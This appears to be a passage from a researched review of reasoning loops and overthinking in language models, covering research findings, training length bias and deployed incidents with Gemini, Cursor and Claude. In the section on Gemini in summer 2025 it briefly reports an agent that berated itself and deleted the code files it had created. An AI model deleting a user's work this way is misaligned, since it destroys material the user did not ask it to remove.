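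The reasoning starts to circle before the words repeat exactly, and this earlier change is more informative. Duan and colleagues built a reasoning graph in which each of their 200 groups of similar sentences is a point, and an arrow joins two points whenever the trace moved from a sentence in one group to a sentence in the other. A trace that makes progress keeps reaching new points, while a trace that is circling keeps returning to the same few. Many of the sentences in these repeated groups expressed doubt or proposed another attempt.

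Duan and colleagues show this for a handful of looping traces, so it isn't clear how often successful reasoning also goes in circles for a while and then recovers. It probably does so fairly often, since a warning system they built on the model's internal states raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of traces that never looped.

Duan and colleagues found another sign of an approaching loop in words such as "But" and "Wait", which tend to appear where the model could go in several directions. They compared 50 traces that looped with 50 that didn't. Just before a loop, these words became unusually frequent, and the model gave earlier copies of them an unusually large share of its attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. They conclude that this imbalance drives the model into the loop. But a model that has run out of useful steps would also write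 "But" and "Wait" more often, in which case the words are a symptom rather than a cause. The researchers didn't test whether removing the words or changing the attention would prevent the loop.

Numerical loops seem to start differently. Some calculations correctly produce a long run of similar digits, such as a string of zeros in a decimal expansion. The run fills the recent context, and the model continues it past the point where it should stop. This may be why numerical loops also affect models with no training in reasoning.

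Duan and colleagues argue that loops persist because of where the model's attention goes. Most of it falls on the first few tokens of the context and the most recent ones, so a plot of it is shaped like a V. This usually works well because recent text tends to be relevant. In a loop, though, the recent text is all repetition, and the earlier reasoning that might help the model get out receives little attention.

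*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attention contributes to loops by adjusting it during generation. The researchers measured how much attention goes to the user's prompt, and how similarly the model distributes its attention over words that occur both in the prompt and in its own text. Both measures began to drift from their normal pattern before the repetition started. When the researchers pushed the attention back towards that pattern, the looping rate fell by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models. Attention therefore contributes to loops, but the effect is moderate. Some of the loops also came from prompts designed to cause them, and these loops may work differently from those that arise on their own.

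### Circuits that copy text

To repeat itself, a model needs some way to copy, and researchers have identified one. Language models contain many attention heads, components that each detect a particular kind of relation between tokens. Some, called induction heads, continue earlier patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, illustrates this with the sequence A B C A B. An earlier head adds information to each token about the one before it, so C contains information about B. When the model reaches the second B, the induction head uses this information to find C and makes C more likely to come next.

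This is useful for tasks such as spelling an unfamiliar name the same way twice or following a format from a few examples. It also makes the model more likely to repeat a sentence that has already occurred. In small models that consist only of attention layers, removing the induction heads severely weakens the ability to learn from examples in the context, so the heads cause that ability. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers removed heads one by one, starting with those that copied least. The model's capacity to copy declined steadily from the first removal, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute to copying.

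*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways in which models waste computing power, reports that certain neurons outside the attention heads amplify the copying signal from induction heads. It also describes a theory that repetition begins when induction heads dominate the output and leave the other heads with little influence.

Copying can't fully explain looping, because something has to produce the first repeat. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) separated the first repeat from the copying that follows, using Pythia, an older family of models with no training in reasoning. They gave the model the openings of 16,000 sentences and let it continue under greedy decoding, which produced repetition in 82% of cases. They then gave it each repeated passage twice in a new prompt, which led it to copy the passage. The output was identical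 in both conditions, so any difference had to be in how the model produced it.

The model gave spontaneous repetition a high probability from the first round, and many heads contributed weakly to it. When the prompt set up the copying, the probability started low and rose steeply, and some heads contributed to breaking the pattern. Two heads were active in both conditions, but in the spontaneous loops they reached full strength only after about two rounds. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that one process produces the first repeats, which then activate the ordinary copying mechanism. This is still a hypothesis, because they estimated each head's contribution from its output and didn't switch heads off. Their main results come from a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

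A model may start to repeat itself because it has no better continuation. Mahaut and Franzon cite earlier evidence that models fall back on repetition when they are uncertain, particularly when they have to retrieve facts, and that small models do this more than large ones. The doom looping in the larger Gemma 4 models, which kept returning to facts they couldn't recall, would fit this explanation, but Lazaridis and colleagues say their experiments don't establish what causes the looping.

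They do provide the most direct causal evidence from a recent family of models. They searched each Gemma 4 model for components that seemed to promote looping and permanently edited them. In the smallest model, E2B, reversing the effect of one neuron removed every loop on the prompts used for the search. In the next size up, they switched off three of 430,080 neurons. The largest model needed changes to 1,062. On new prompts and random seeds, loops across the four models fell from 46 to 12 in 384 responses.

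The controls make it doubtful that these neurons are where loops come from. Lazaridis and colleagues also edited randomly chosen components of the same kind and number, and in some settings these edits worked about as well as edits to the selected ones. When they repeated the search on other looping responses, they found different layers and largely different neurons. In E2B, edits worked best in layers earlier than those that most strongly produced the repeated word, perhaps because they kept the model from entering the loop. Lazaridis and colleagues conclude that small edits can suppress particular loops, but that they haven't found a general looping circuit.

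It is also unclear how much of the tendency comes from the training data and how much from the network. Li and colleagues showed that reducing a model's exposure to repetition during training reduces repetition in its output. But the training text alone doesn't determine how much a model repeats. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) started models from two random tokens and repeatedly added the most likely next token, letting the model see only the latest two. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters ended up repeating one token forever from 43% of starting points. A GPT-Neo model of similar size, trained on the same collection of text, did so from 5%. Larger GPT-Neo models often reached the same token as Pythia, a line break, but moved on from it. These results are little guide to long reasoning traces, because in most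 of the models checked the effect disappeared when they could see 16 tokens.

### Does reinforcement learning reward needless length?

Watson and Hessami conjectured that "obsessive" reasoning arises because training over-rewards verbosity or thoroughness. The obvious place to look for this is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to the same question and rewards each one by how it compares with the others.

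*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies a length bias in GRPO, which divides the reward or penalty for an answer by the answer's length. If a wrong answer gets a penalty of 1, each token is penalised by 0.002 in a 500-token answer but by only 0.0002 in a 5,000-token one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, although it favours short answers among correct ones. As a result, a model that often fails could learn to write longer wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote more than one trained only on correct answers, and argues that people often mistake the extra length for better reasoning.

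Papers disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *R²PO* (2026), a model's wrong answers to school mathematics problems grew by only 5% in an early phase of GRPO training, from an average of 281 tokens to 295, while its correct answers stayed at 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also judges the bias in GRPO to be minor, because the effects of correct and incorrect answers roughly cancel out. *Cliff* (2026) argues that GRPO lengthens answers only when the correct ones in a group are already longer than the incorrect ones, so a model can't gain by padding. That conclusion follows if every token counts equally, but tokens don't count equally when training divides by length.

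The evidence that training can reward needless length is much stronger, at least for chat, when the score comes from a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that GRPO with such a score doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified method achieved comparable or better quality with an average of 1,178 tokens, so nearly all the added text was unnecessary.

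None of these experiments counted loops, and a long answer doesn't necessarily contain one. In the closest comparison, Pipis and colleagues tested Phi-4-reasoning and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a version with some additional reinforcement learning. Under greedy decoding, Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of responses and Phi-4-reasoning-plus in 45%. This comparison covers only one pair of models and a small amount of reinforcement learning, so it can't rule out a larger effect elsewhere. But Phi-4-reasoning already looped heavily when it had only been trained to imitate another model's reasoning.

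## When does long reasoning become excessive?

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the expected result. A long trace isn't necessarily excessive, since a hard problem may take 20,000 tokens of useful reasoning, but 900 tokens are far too many for adding 2 and 3.

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) expresses this as a formula. If Acc(t) is a model's accuracy when it reasons for t tokens, the marginal utility of another 500 tokens is

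MU(t) = Acc(t + 500) − Acc(t)

Suppose accuracy on a set of hard problems rises from 40% to 43% between 15,000 and 15,500 tokens. Those 500 tokens are useful, even though they come late in a very long trace. If accuracy on easy problems is 98% at both 1,000 and 1,500 tokens, the extra 500 are wasted, and if it falls to 97%, they are harmful. The formula doesn't account for the compute that extra tokens use. A gain of a tenth of a point may justify that compute for a medical question but not for a quiz.

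*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) initially defines excessive reasoning by how much text the model generates. This definition is reasonable for the simple questions the paper studies, where a short answer is enough, but on hard problems it would classify necessary reasoning as excessive.

### Tokens after the first correct answer

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu et al., 2024) proposes a measure called outcome efficiency, which is the number of tokens up to the first correct answer divided by the total number of tokens in the response. If a model first reaches the correct answer at token 400 and stops at token 2,000, its outcome efficiency is 0.2. A response that never contains the correct answer scores 0. The model's overall score is the average across all problems.

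Chen and colleagues describe how QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, added 2 and 3. It reached the correct answer within 39 tokens but wrote 901 in total, for an efficiency of 4.3%. It presented 13 solutions, including one in binary and one in Roman numerals. The researchers sorted these into seven strategies, so six solutions repeated an approach the model had already used.

On MATH500, a set of 500 high-school contest problems, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 52.3% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.0%. Both scored lower on elementary-school word problems, where they also wrote more separate solutions. In more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct. These results are for the first generation of reasoning models.

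The efficiency measure gives no credit for checking, so a model that solves a problem in 400 tokens and spends another 100 on a single check scores 0.8. The score also depends on accuracy as well as length, so a conventional model that gives one solution and stops has an efficiency equal to its accuracy. And because a correct answer anywhere in the response counts, a model that finds the right answer at token 400 of a 2,000-token response and then abandons it for a wrong one still scores 0.2.

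### Stopping the same trace at different points

A newer method measures how later reasoning affects accuracy. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut each reasoning trace roughly every 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from the reasoning up to each cut. This gave them an accuracy for every stopping point. They then found the earliest point with the highest accuracy and calculated the share of reasoning tokens that came after it and how far accuracy had fallen by the end of the trace.

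They tested six open models on contest mathematics, science questions and programming. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy peaked, and final accuracy was 9.03 percentage points below the peak. A larger share of tokens after the peak did not always mean a larger drop in accuracy. On MATH500, 78.8% of the tokens came after the peak, but accuracy fell by only 1.83 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, 61.4% came after the peak and accuracy fell by 16.98 points. The models date from 2025, so these results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

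The drop of 9.03 points can overstate the harm from extra reasoning, because Guan and colleagues choose the best stopping point separately for each trace, after seeing the results. A trace that goes from right to wrong adds to the average drop, but one that goes from wrong to right counts as zero instead of offsetting it. Chance also inflates the best point's accuracy. Suppose a model had a 50% chance of answering correctly at each of 30 stopping points, about as many as an average trace contains. With 16 answers per point, the best of the 30 would score about 75% by luck alone. The method would then show a drop of about 25 points and place more than half the trace after that point, even though the extra reasoning had done no harm.

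Real traces are probably much less noisy than this, because the model often settles on an answer and the 16 attempts then agree. Guan and colleagues also compared neighbouring stopping points, which doesn't require choosing a peak. Most later steps left accuracy unchanged. Among the steps that changed it, decreases became more common relative to increases, and in some late stretches they outnumbered them. So there is good evidence that much late reasoning is redundant, and weaker evidence that a large part of it is harmful.

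A model can't use the peak as a stopping rule, because finding it requires knowing the correct answer. The peak's position also varies between traces. For two traces from the same model on the same problem, the share of tokens after the peak differed by about 20 percentage points on average.

### Rumination in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) identifies four stages in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. The model first restates the problem. In the "bloom" stage, it breaks the problem into parts and reaches a first answer. It then reconsiders its earlier work in one or more reconstruction cycles, which often start with "Wait" or "Alternatively". Finally, it expresses confidence and commits to an answer. The researchers used GPT-4o to label these stages in 400 traces and inspected its labels.

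Marjanović and colleagues found that the first and last stages of reasoning took about the same time in all four kinds of task they examined. Most of the variation in length came from the reconstruction cycles. Some cycles tried a new approach, usually at length, and some started one and dropped it. Others went back to a formulation that the model had already examined, which the researchers call rumination.

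One example is a school problem about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre. DeepSeek-R1 quickly found the answer, 3. It then checked what "half that much" referred to, interpreted it as half of the blue, and got 3 again. It repeated this check twice more in slightly different words, with the same result each time. This is a short semantic loop, but the model exited it without help and answered correctly.

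Rumination can also follow a real conflict between results. In another problem, eight people sit at a round table and three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. The model treated the three as a block and got 720 seatings, which is correct. It then fixed Pierre's seat and got 240, which counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle of the three. Any of the three could be in the middle, so the total is three times 240, or 720. The model didn't make this connection. It was still comparing the two results in its 13th cycle, and in its 20th it got 480. Continuing was reasonable because the two methods had given different answers, but repeating them didn't explain the difference.

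Marjanović and colleagues measured rumination by calculating how often five-word sequences recur in a trace. The rate was higher for harder problems. This measure is rough, because long calculations repeat phrases for harmless reasons and harder problems produce longer calculations. The researchers also think moderate rumination may help the model verify its work.

### How accuracy changes with length

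Marjanović and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 fifty times, and grouped the traces for each problem by length. For several problems, and for the set as a whole, accuracy rose with length and then fell. In multiplication, the same pattern appeared at intermediate difficulty, with numbers of seven to eleven digits. The model always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed with numbers of more than twelve. In later tests, Qwen3 and gpt-oss also performed best within a range of trace lengths.

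This doesn't show that the extra length caused the errors. Marjanović and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. A model that has taken a wrong approach may keep trying until it gives up, so the error causes the length. Or the model may find the correct answer, wrongly reject it and end up with a different one, which would mean that further reasoning did harm. They also caution that their results aren't evidence against giving models more time, because a model may need a longer trace to solve some problems.

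Experiments that control the length of reasoning are better evidence of cause. On grade-school problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1,388 reasoning tokens on average, and Marjanović and colleagues could cut its output by nearly half with little loss of accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* also tested longer reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to finish early. At about 7,000 tokens, the model began to change right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and this happened sooner on easier problems. But repeatedly adding "Wait" puts a model that would have stopped at 2,000 tokens in an unusual position, so the result is a better guide to forced reasoning than to reasoning the model continues by itself.

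One explanation for the rise and fall is that errors accumulate. Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier but also adds chances to make an error. If each step has a 1% chance of an uncorrected error, a chain of 100 steps is free of such errors 37% of the time and a chain of 300 steps only 5% of the time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises work by Wu and colleagues that explains the curve this way and finds that more capable models do best with shorter traces. More capable models don't always do best with shorter traces, however. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what characters in a story believe. On one benchmark, an 8B Qwen model did best with a limit of 1,000 tokens and a 32B model with 2,000, but on another the 32B model did best with 1,000. A single token limit for all models and tasks would therefore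 be a poor definition of excess.

A long trace can still contain too little reasoning about promising approaches. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that early reasoning models often abandoned such approaches too soon on hard problems, a fault it calls underthinking. The models' wrong responses switched approach more often and used more tokens than their correct ones. Shortening such a trace wouldn't help unless the model also pursued good approaches for longer.

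### Where correct answers appear in puzzle traces

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025, presented at NeurIPS), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used puzzles to vary difficulty more precisely than contest problems allow. They extracted the solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed within its reasoning and checked every move with a simulator.

On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it found wrong solutions first and correct ones later, so the long trace was useful. On the hardest puzzles, it found no correct solution and often stuck with an early wrong one for the rest of the trace. In the Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of disks between three pegs, puzzles with one to four disks were easy and those with five to seven were medium. With eight or more disks, accuracy was close to zero throughout the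 trace.

The paper became famous for a different claim, that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses beyond a certain difficulty. Near that point the models also wrote shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the design of the tests produced the collapse. One puzzle, River Crossing, requires pairs of people to cross a river under certain restrictions. It has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues counted these cases as failures.

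Lawsen's other main objection concerned the Tower of Hanoi. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a full solution for 15 disks lists at least 32,767. At about ten tokens per move, that exceeds the 64,000-token limit. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the moves, the programs were usually correct, though he ran only a few trials. He acknowledged that most models fail before nine disks, well within the limit, and attributed those failures to models cutting their answers short before reaching it.

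In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing cases with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi cases with more than 12 disks. They replied that output limits can't explain the remaining failures. With eight disks, for example, the solution has 255 moves, and the first mistake typically came at around move 40. A model that only cut its answer short would have made no mistake before stopping.

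In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found some support for each side. When they asked for only a few moves at a time, so that output length could hardly matter, the model still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks. But it solved River Crossing with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four. The hardest River Crossing cases had four or five pairs and a boat that held three, so the number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty.

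These objections weaken the general claim about a collapse more than the finding about easy and medium puzzles, which doesn't depend on impossible cases or very long answers. But that finding comes from only one model, released in early 2025, and the prompt told it to write out a complete list of moves for every solution it explored, which may have affected how many solutions it tried.

### How often checks change the answer

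If extra reasoning consists mostly of checks, its value depends on how often those checks find a mistake. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. The study used a language model to find every point where a trace reached a candidate answer, and counted the text between consecutive candidates as a reflection.

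Kang and colleagues found that more than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning they repeated the previous answer or gave another that was equally correct or incorrect. Reflections that turned a wrong answer into a right one usually made up less than 2% of the total. Depending on the model, the text after the first candidate answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The gain can exceed 2 points because a response usually contains several reflections, each of which could correct the answer. The models checked more on easier problems, as did those that Chen and colleagues tested.

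The "confirmatory" category includes checks in which the model kept a wrong answer. Those checks were needed but failed, which is a different problem from repeatedly checking a correct answer.

Checks within a solution seem to find errors more often than checks of a complete answer. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label reflective steps as "rethinking", in which a model changes its approach, or "rechecking", in which it verifies a result it already has. In traces from Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up 40% to 58% of all reflective steps. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result, so at most 5% to 15% found an error, which is still several times the rate for complete answers.

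*ReasoningFlow* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It counted an average of 19.1 checks per trace in the middle of the reasoning and 6.1 checks of the final answer. When a model explicitly corrected a step midway, the corrected step was more likely than the original to be right and to contribute to a correct final answer. Most checks of the final answer just restated it. An early check can also keep later steps from building on a mistake, a benefit researchers miss when they compare only successive final answers.

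Checks may help in training too. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on traces cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text the same. The models trained on traces with six candidates scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that longer traces show the model several ways to solve the same problem. Developers may therefore have good reason to train on repeated checks, even if the resulting model makes many that it doesn't need.

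### Why a check that finds nothing can be worthwhile

A low rate of corrections doesn't prove that checking is excessive. Suppose a model answers 100 problems and gets 80 right at the first attempt. It then checks every answer and changes only three, all from wrong to right. Accuracy rises from 80% to 83%, even though 97% of the checks changed nothing. The model couldn't have made only the three useful checks, because the wrong answers hadn't been identified yet. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on its expected benefit before the result is known, compared with the computation it takes and the risk of changing a correct answer to a wrong one.

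Later reasoning sometimes corrects errors made earlier in a trace. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 24 traces that had a correct final answer but a mistake in the reasoning. In eight of them, the model had either corrected the mistake before its conclusion or made it in a line of reasoning it was only exploring. Removing all checks could make some of these answers wrong. When Kang and colleagues cut reflections short, the models used 24.5% fewer tokens but lost up to 2.9 points of accuracy.

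This argument is strongest for a first check, or for one that uses a different method. It is much weaker for the fourth look at "half that much", since a check that repeats the same reasoning will usually repeat any mistake in it. The value of a check is also partly predictable. Long and colleagues collected past checks and recorded whether each had found an error. When a model began a new check, they looked up similar ones and told the model to move on if those had rarely been useful. This reduced token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy, so at least some unnecessary checks can be recognised before the model makes them.

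## What has been recorded in deployed systems?

Most public evidence of loops in commercial products comes from bug reports on developer forums. Many include the repeated text, the name of the model and the version of the software, so they are good evidence that loops happen, but poor evidence of how often, because people rarely post about sessions that went well. Google and Anthropic have also published a few statements and figures about their own models.

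### Gemini in summer 2025

The best-known case involved Google's Gemini running in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. A Reddit user had asked it to fix a bug, and after repeated failures it wrote that it was a disgrace to its profession, then to its family, its species, the planet, and eventually all possible and impossible universes. It then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times, PC Gamer reported. Its sentences at first differed only in their endings, then became identical. Duan and colleagues saw a similar progression from variation to exact copying in open models.

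Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* also describes a screenshot from June 2025. In it, Gemini called itself a fool, wrote that it had made too many mistakes to be trusted, and deleted the code files it had created. This example shows self-criticism followed by a destructive action, but not necessarily a loop.

On 7 August 2025, Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called the problem an "annoying infinite looping bug" and wrote that the company was working on a fix. According to Windows Central, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Ars Technica that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that Google had already released updates to reduce it.

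That figure is hard to interpret because it is only an upper limit and "traffic" could mean sessions or tokens. If one session in 1,000 gets stuck and produces 50 times as much text as a normal one, loops affect 0.1% of sessions but account for almost 5% of the text.

The press coverage is also little help in estimating frequency, because it drew on a small number of posts. Business Insider, for instance, described two posts that an X user shared. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* groups the reports from June to early August into a single record.

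Gemini also looped that summer without insulting itself. In *Crazy Thought Loop*, a thread on Cursor's forum, users described the model repeating one sentence endlessly after a June update. One user saw an action loop, in which the model apologised repeatedly while trying to apply the same code 20 times in a row. The fault therefore seems to have been broader than the self-criticism that attracted attention.

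### Gemini 3 and the token limit

Reports of loops continued with Gemini 3. A developer, Tommy_Asai, posted the most detailed one in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a thread on Google's developer forum. The problem was public by 25 February 2026, when the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview Bug*, advised developers to send logic and mathematics problems to a different Gemini model.

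Asai ran the model on hundreds of basic programming exercises. One was to write a function that flips every binary digit of a number except the first and the last, so that 9 (1001) becomes 15 (1111). The model tested its solution on 67,108,863 and found the result correct, then did the same for 67,108,864, 134,217,727 and 134,217,728, and went on like this until it reached the token limit.

Asai describes the model as counting upwards from n to n + 1 and n + 2, but these four numbers are 2²⁶, 2²⁷ and the numbers just below them. They are sensible numbers to test because a number gains a binary digit at each power of two. The checks stopped being useful because every one succeeded and the model kept checking. A detector that looks for repeated text could miss this loop, as it could miss the numbered list of constellations.

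In the response that Asai published, the model used 15,356 tokens for reasoning and 640 for its answer, which consisted of more checks. It then hit the limit of about 16,000 tokens without giving a solution. Asai saw the same failure with a limit of 32,000 and estimated that it affected 3–5% of requests when more than 100 were sent at once.

Nobody outside Google could read most of that reasoning. The part that the API (the interface through which other programs use the model) labelled as thought appears to be a summary. Only the total of 15,356 tokens is known, and some of them may have been useful work before the loop began. Asai thought that the API had cut the reasoning off at the limit and wrongly returned the last part as the answer. But the API counted the 640 tokens separately from the reasoning, so the model may instead have finished its reasoning and kept checking in the answer.

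Someone replying for Google tried to reproduce the loop, failed, and asked for Asai's settings, which included a temperature of zero and the highest level of thinking. Another reply recommended a temperature of 1.0, saying that at zero the model can get trapped on the single most likely path. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* also recommends 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. In the tests on open models, looping was likewise most common at low temperatures. Asai's estimate of 3–5% therefore applies to a temperature that Google advises against.

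The developer who started the thread *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip* was unhappy with the advice, complaining that at a temperature of 1.0 the model made many changes to code that nobody had asked for. Some newer models no longer let developers choose the temperature. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation, that model ignores any temperature a developer sets.

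Low temperature probably doesn't explain every case. In *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3*, another thread on Google's forum, one developer described Gemini 3 Flash writing "end.end.end" until it ran out of tokens. The developer had required answers in a fixed format, called a schema. Software can enforce a schema by blocking every token that would break it, and the developer concluded that this had left the model no permitted way to finish. Moving the format instructions into the prompt solved the problem. The diagnosis is plausible, and Chen and Wang also found more looping when prompts asked for structured output. But the fix both removed the restriction and changed the prompt, so it doesn't show which change stopped the looping.

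Several other Gemini loops consist of statements that the work is over. In *Gemini3 infinite loop* (2025), a Cursor user reports the model cycling through "I'll submit", "I'll write", "I'll confirm" and "Done". Carlos01, in *[Bug] Gemini 3.1 Pro leaking raw _thought blocks*, reports a similar case in a February 2026 build of Antigravity, Google's coding program. When Carlos01 asked a routine question about starting two pieces of software, the model printed its reasoning and then hundreds of lines such as "Done", "Outputting…" and "End thought".

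To end the reasoning, the model has to produce a special marker and the software has to recognise it. Writing "End thought" isn't enough. Either step could have failed here. Phi-4-reasoning got stuck at a similar point in contest problems.

### Cursor in spring 2026

Cursor offers models from several companies, and its Auto mode chooses one for the user. Two of the three reports from spring 2026 involve Auto mode, so the users didn't know which model had looped.

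In *Cursor stuck thinking*, a user of a build from 3 March 2026 reports that the agent produced about 256 kB of reasoning. The published sample repeats a set of instructions about tools, including a rule to prefer a specific tool to a general one. Each copy is about 1,100 characters long, so 256 kB could hold more than 200 copies. Short phrases such as "Let's go", "Go!" and "I will output the thought block right now" appear between the copies. The editor no longer responded properly, and the user eventually stopped the agent.

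Someone replying for Cursor called this a known issue with Auto mode. Cursor has software that is supposed to detect loops, but it missed this one. The person advised stopping the agent and starting a new chat.

The user in *Agent Enters Infinite Reasoning Loop During Normal Usage* was running a build from 17 March. The agent repeated the same reasoning and never replied, and the same input always triggered the loop. Most of the other users couldn't reproduce their loops, so this case would have been unusually useful for debugging. Cursor again called the issue known, asked for the request ID, and suggested choosing a specific model instead of Auto.

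The third case involved a known model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a long planning session with an April build of Cursor's command-line program, the model filled about 1,000 tokens of its reasoning with the word "are". The user reported this under the title *"are" you chewing my tokens?* and said that Cursor still worked. Cursor replied that it had already seen this type of bug with DeepSeek and with Codex, OpenAI's coding model. As a workaround, it suggested interrupting the model and running the request again.

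This loop is as simple as the ones GPT-2 produced in 2019, although Opus 4.6 is a far more capable model. We can't estimate how often such loops occur from one instance, but it shows that verbatim loops also occur outside the small open models that researchers usually test.

### What developers have reported about their own models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists "self-correction loops" among the complaints of employees who tried early versions. The model kept reconsidering its answer or rechecking answers it had already verified, especially at higher effort levels (effort is a setting for how much work the model puts into a response). Outside testers also noticed overthinking, with worse results at higher effort.

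Anthropic doesn't report how common these complaints were, and notes that some of the feedback disagreed with its own measurements. On FrontierCode, a set of 150 programming tasks, the model scored lower when effort was set above "high". This is consistent with the outside testers' complaints, though the score could have fallen for other reasons.

Anthropic reports these rates only for training. It graded a sample of training responses and counted those in which the model, at least ten times, committed to an answer and then reversed it. The share never exceeded 4% for Opus 5, but it exceeded 10% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, early in the final phase of training. In one response, Opus 5 switched answers 30 times on a probability problem with two defensible answers.

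These figures are a poor guide to looping in the finished product. Training problems may be harder or more ambiguous than users' questions, and the rates come from versions of the model that were still changing. The measure can catch semantic loops, but a response that reverses itself ten times isn't a loop if each reversal brings in a new argument.

Google's public statements about newer Gemini models contain less detail. Nokiapoweruser, a technology news site, reported that Google had found the cause of unusually frequent looping in Gemini 3.5 Flash, released a corrected version and reset users' weekly quotas. The article paraphrases Google's announcement and doesn't give the cause or how often the looping occurred. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Constantly Repeating itself*, a developer's post on Google's forum, also links the looping to a recent update of the model, but it is unclear whether that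 update caused the problem or was meant to fix it.

Google claims in *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* that developers can build agents with this later model while "substantially reducing failed loops and errors". It gives no figure with the claim, and the phrase is ambiguous. Developers also use "loop" for an agent's normal cycle of acting and reading the result, so a failed loop could be a cycle that ended in an error. Google also warns in the guide that the model can use more tokens on complex tasks by design, because it takes smaller steps and verifies its work along the way. A user who sees only a growing token count would find it hard to distinguish this from overthinking.

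### Is the model or the surrounding software at fault?

A deployed product includes the model, the software that runs it on the company's servers, and often an agent program that writes the prompts, carries out the actions and selects what stays in the context. Any of these could start a loop or fail to stop one.

In some reports, the model changes while the software stays roughly the same. In *Gemini repeats itself, sometimes in infinite loops*, a Google employee building a coding agent describes Gemini 2.5 Pro repeating sentences, sometimes forever, after reading a folder of documents. The same prompt and tools worked well with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other reports involve the same model in different programs. A Cursor representative who answered the 2025 report *Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes repeats itself forever* blamed the model, which they had also seen loop in Google AI Studio.

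These comparisons are informal but good evidence that the choice of model matters. They don't rule out the software as a cause, because a prompt or tool can work well with one model and badly with another.

In a complaint titled *Gemini 3.5 Flash (High)*, an Antigravity user says the model read the same files three or four times before doing anything with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models did not do this with the same files and instructions. The user suspected compaction, in which the agent program shortens the context to make room. If compaction removes the contents of a file, the model can reasonably read it again. The program may then need to compact the context again, which repeats the cycle. This would mean the program causes the loop, but it doesn't explain why the other models avoided it.

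The 256 kB of tool instructions in Cursor may also have come from somewhere else. Carlos01's leaked text from Gemini 3.1 Pro in Antigravity, which belongs to a different company, began with the same heading, "CRITICAL INSTRUCTION 1", and also concerned a tool called view_file. Cursor's Auto mode may have chosen a Gemini model, and the instructions may have come from that model's training or from Google's servers. Alternatively, both programs may put similar instructions in their prompts. The reports don't show which explanation is correct.

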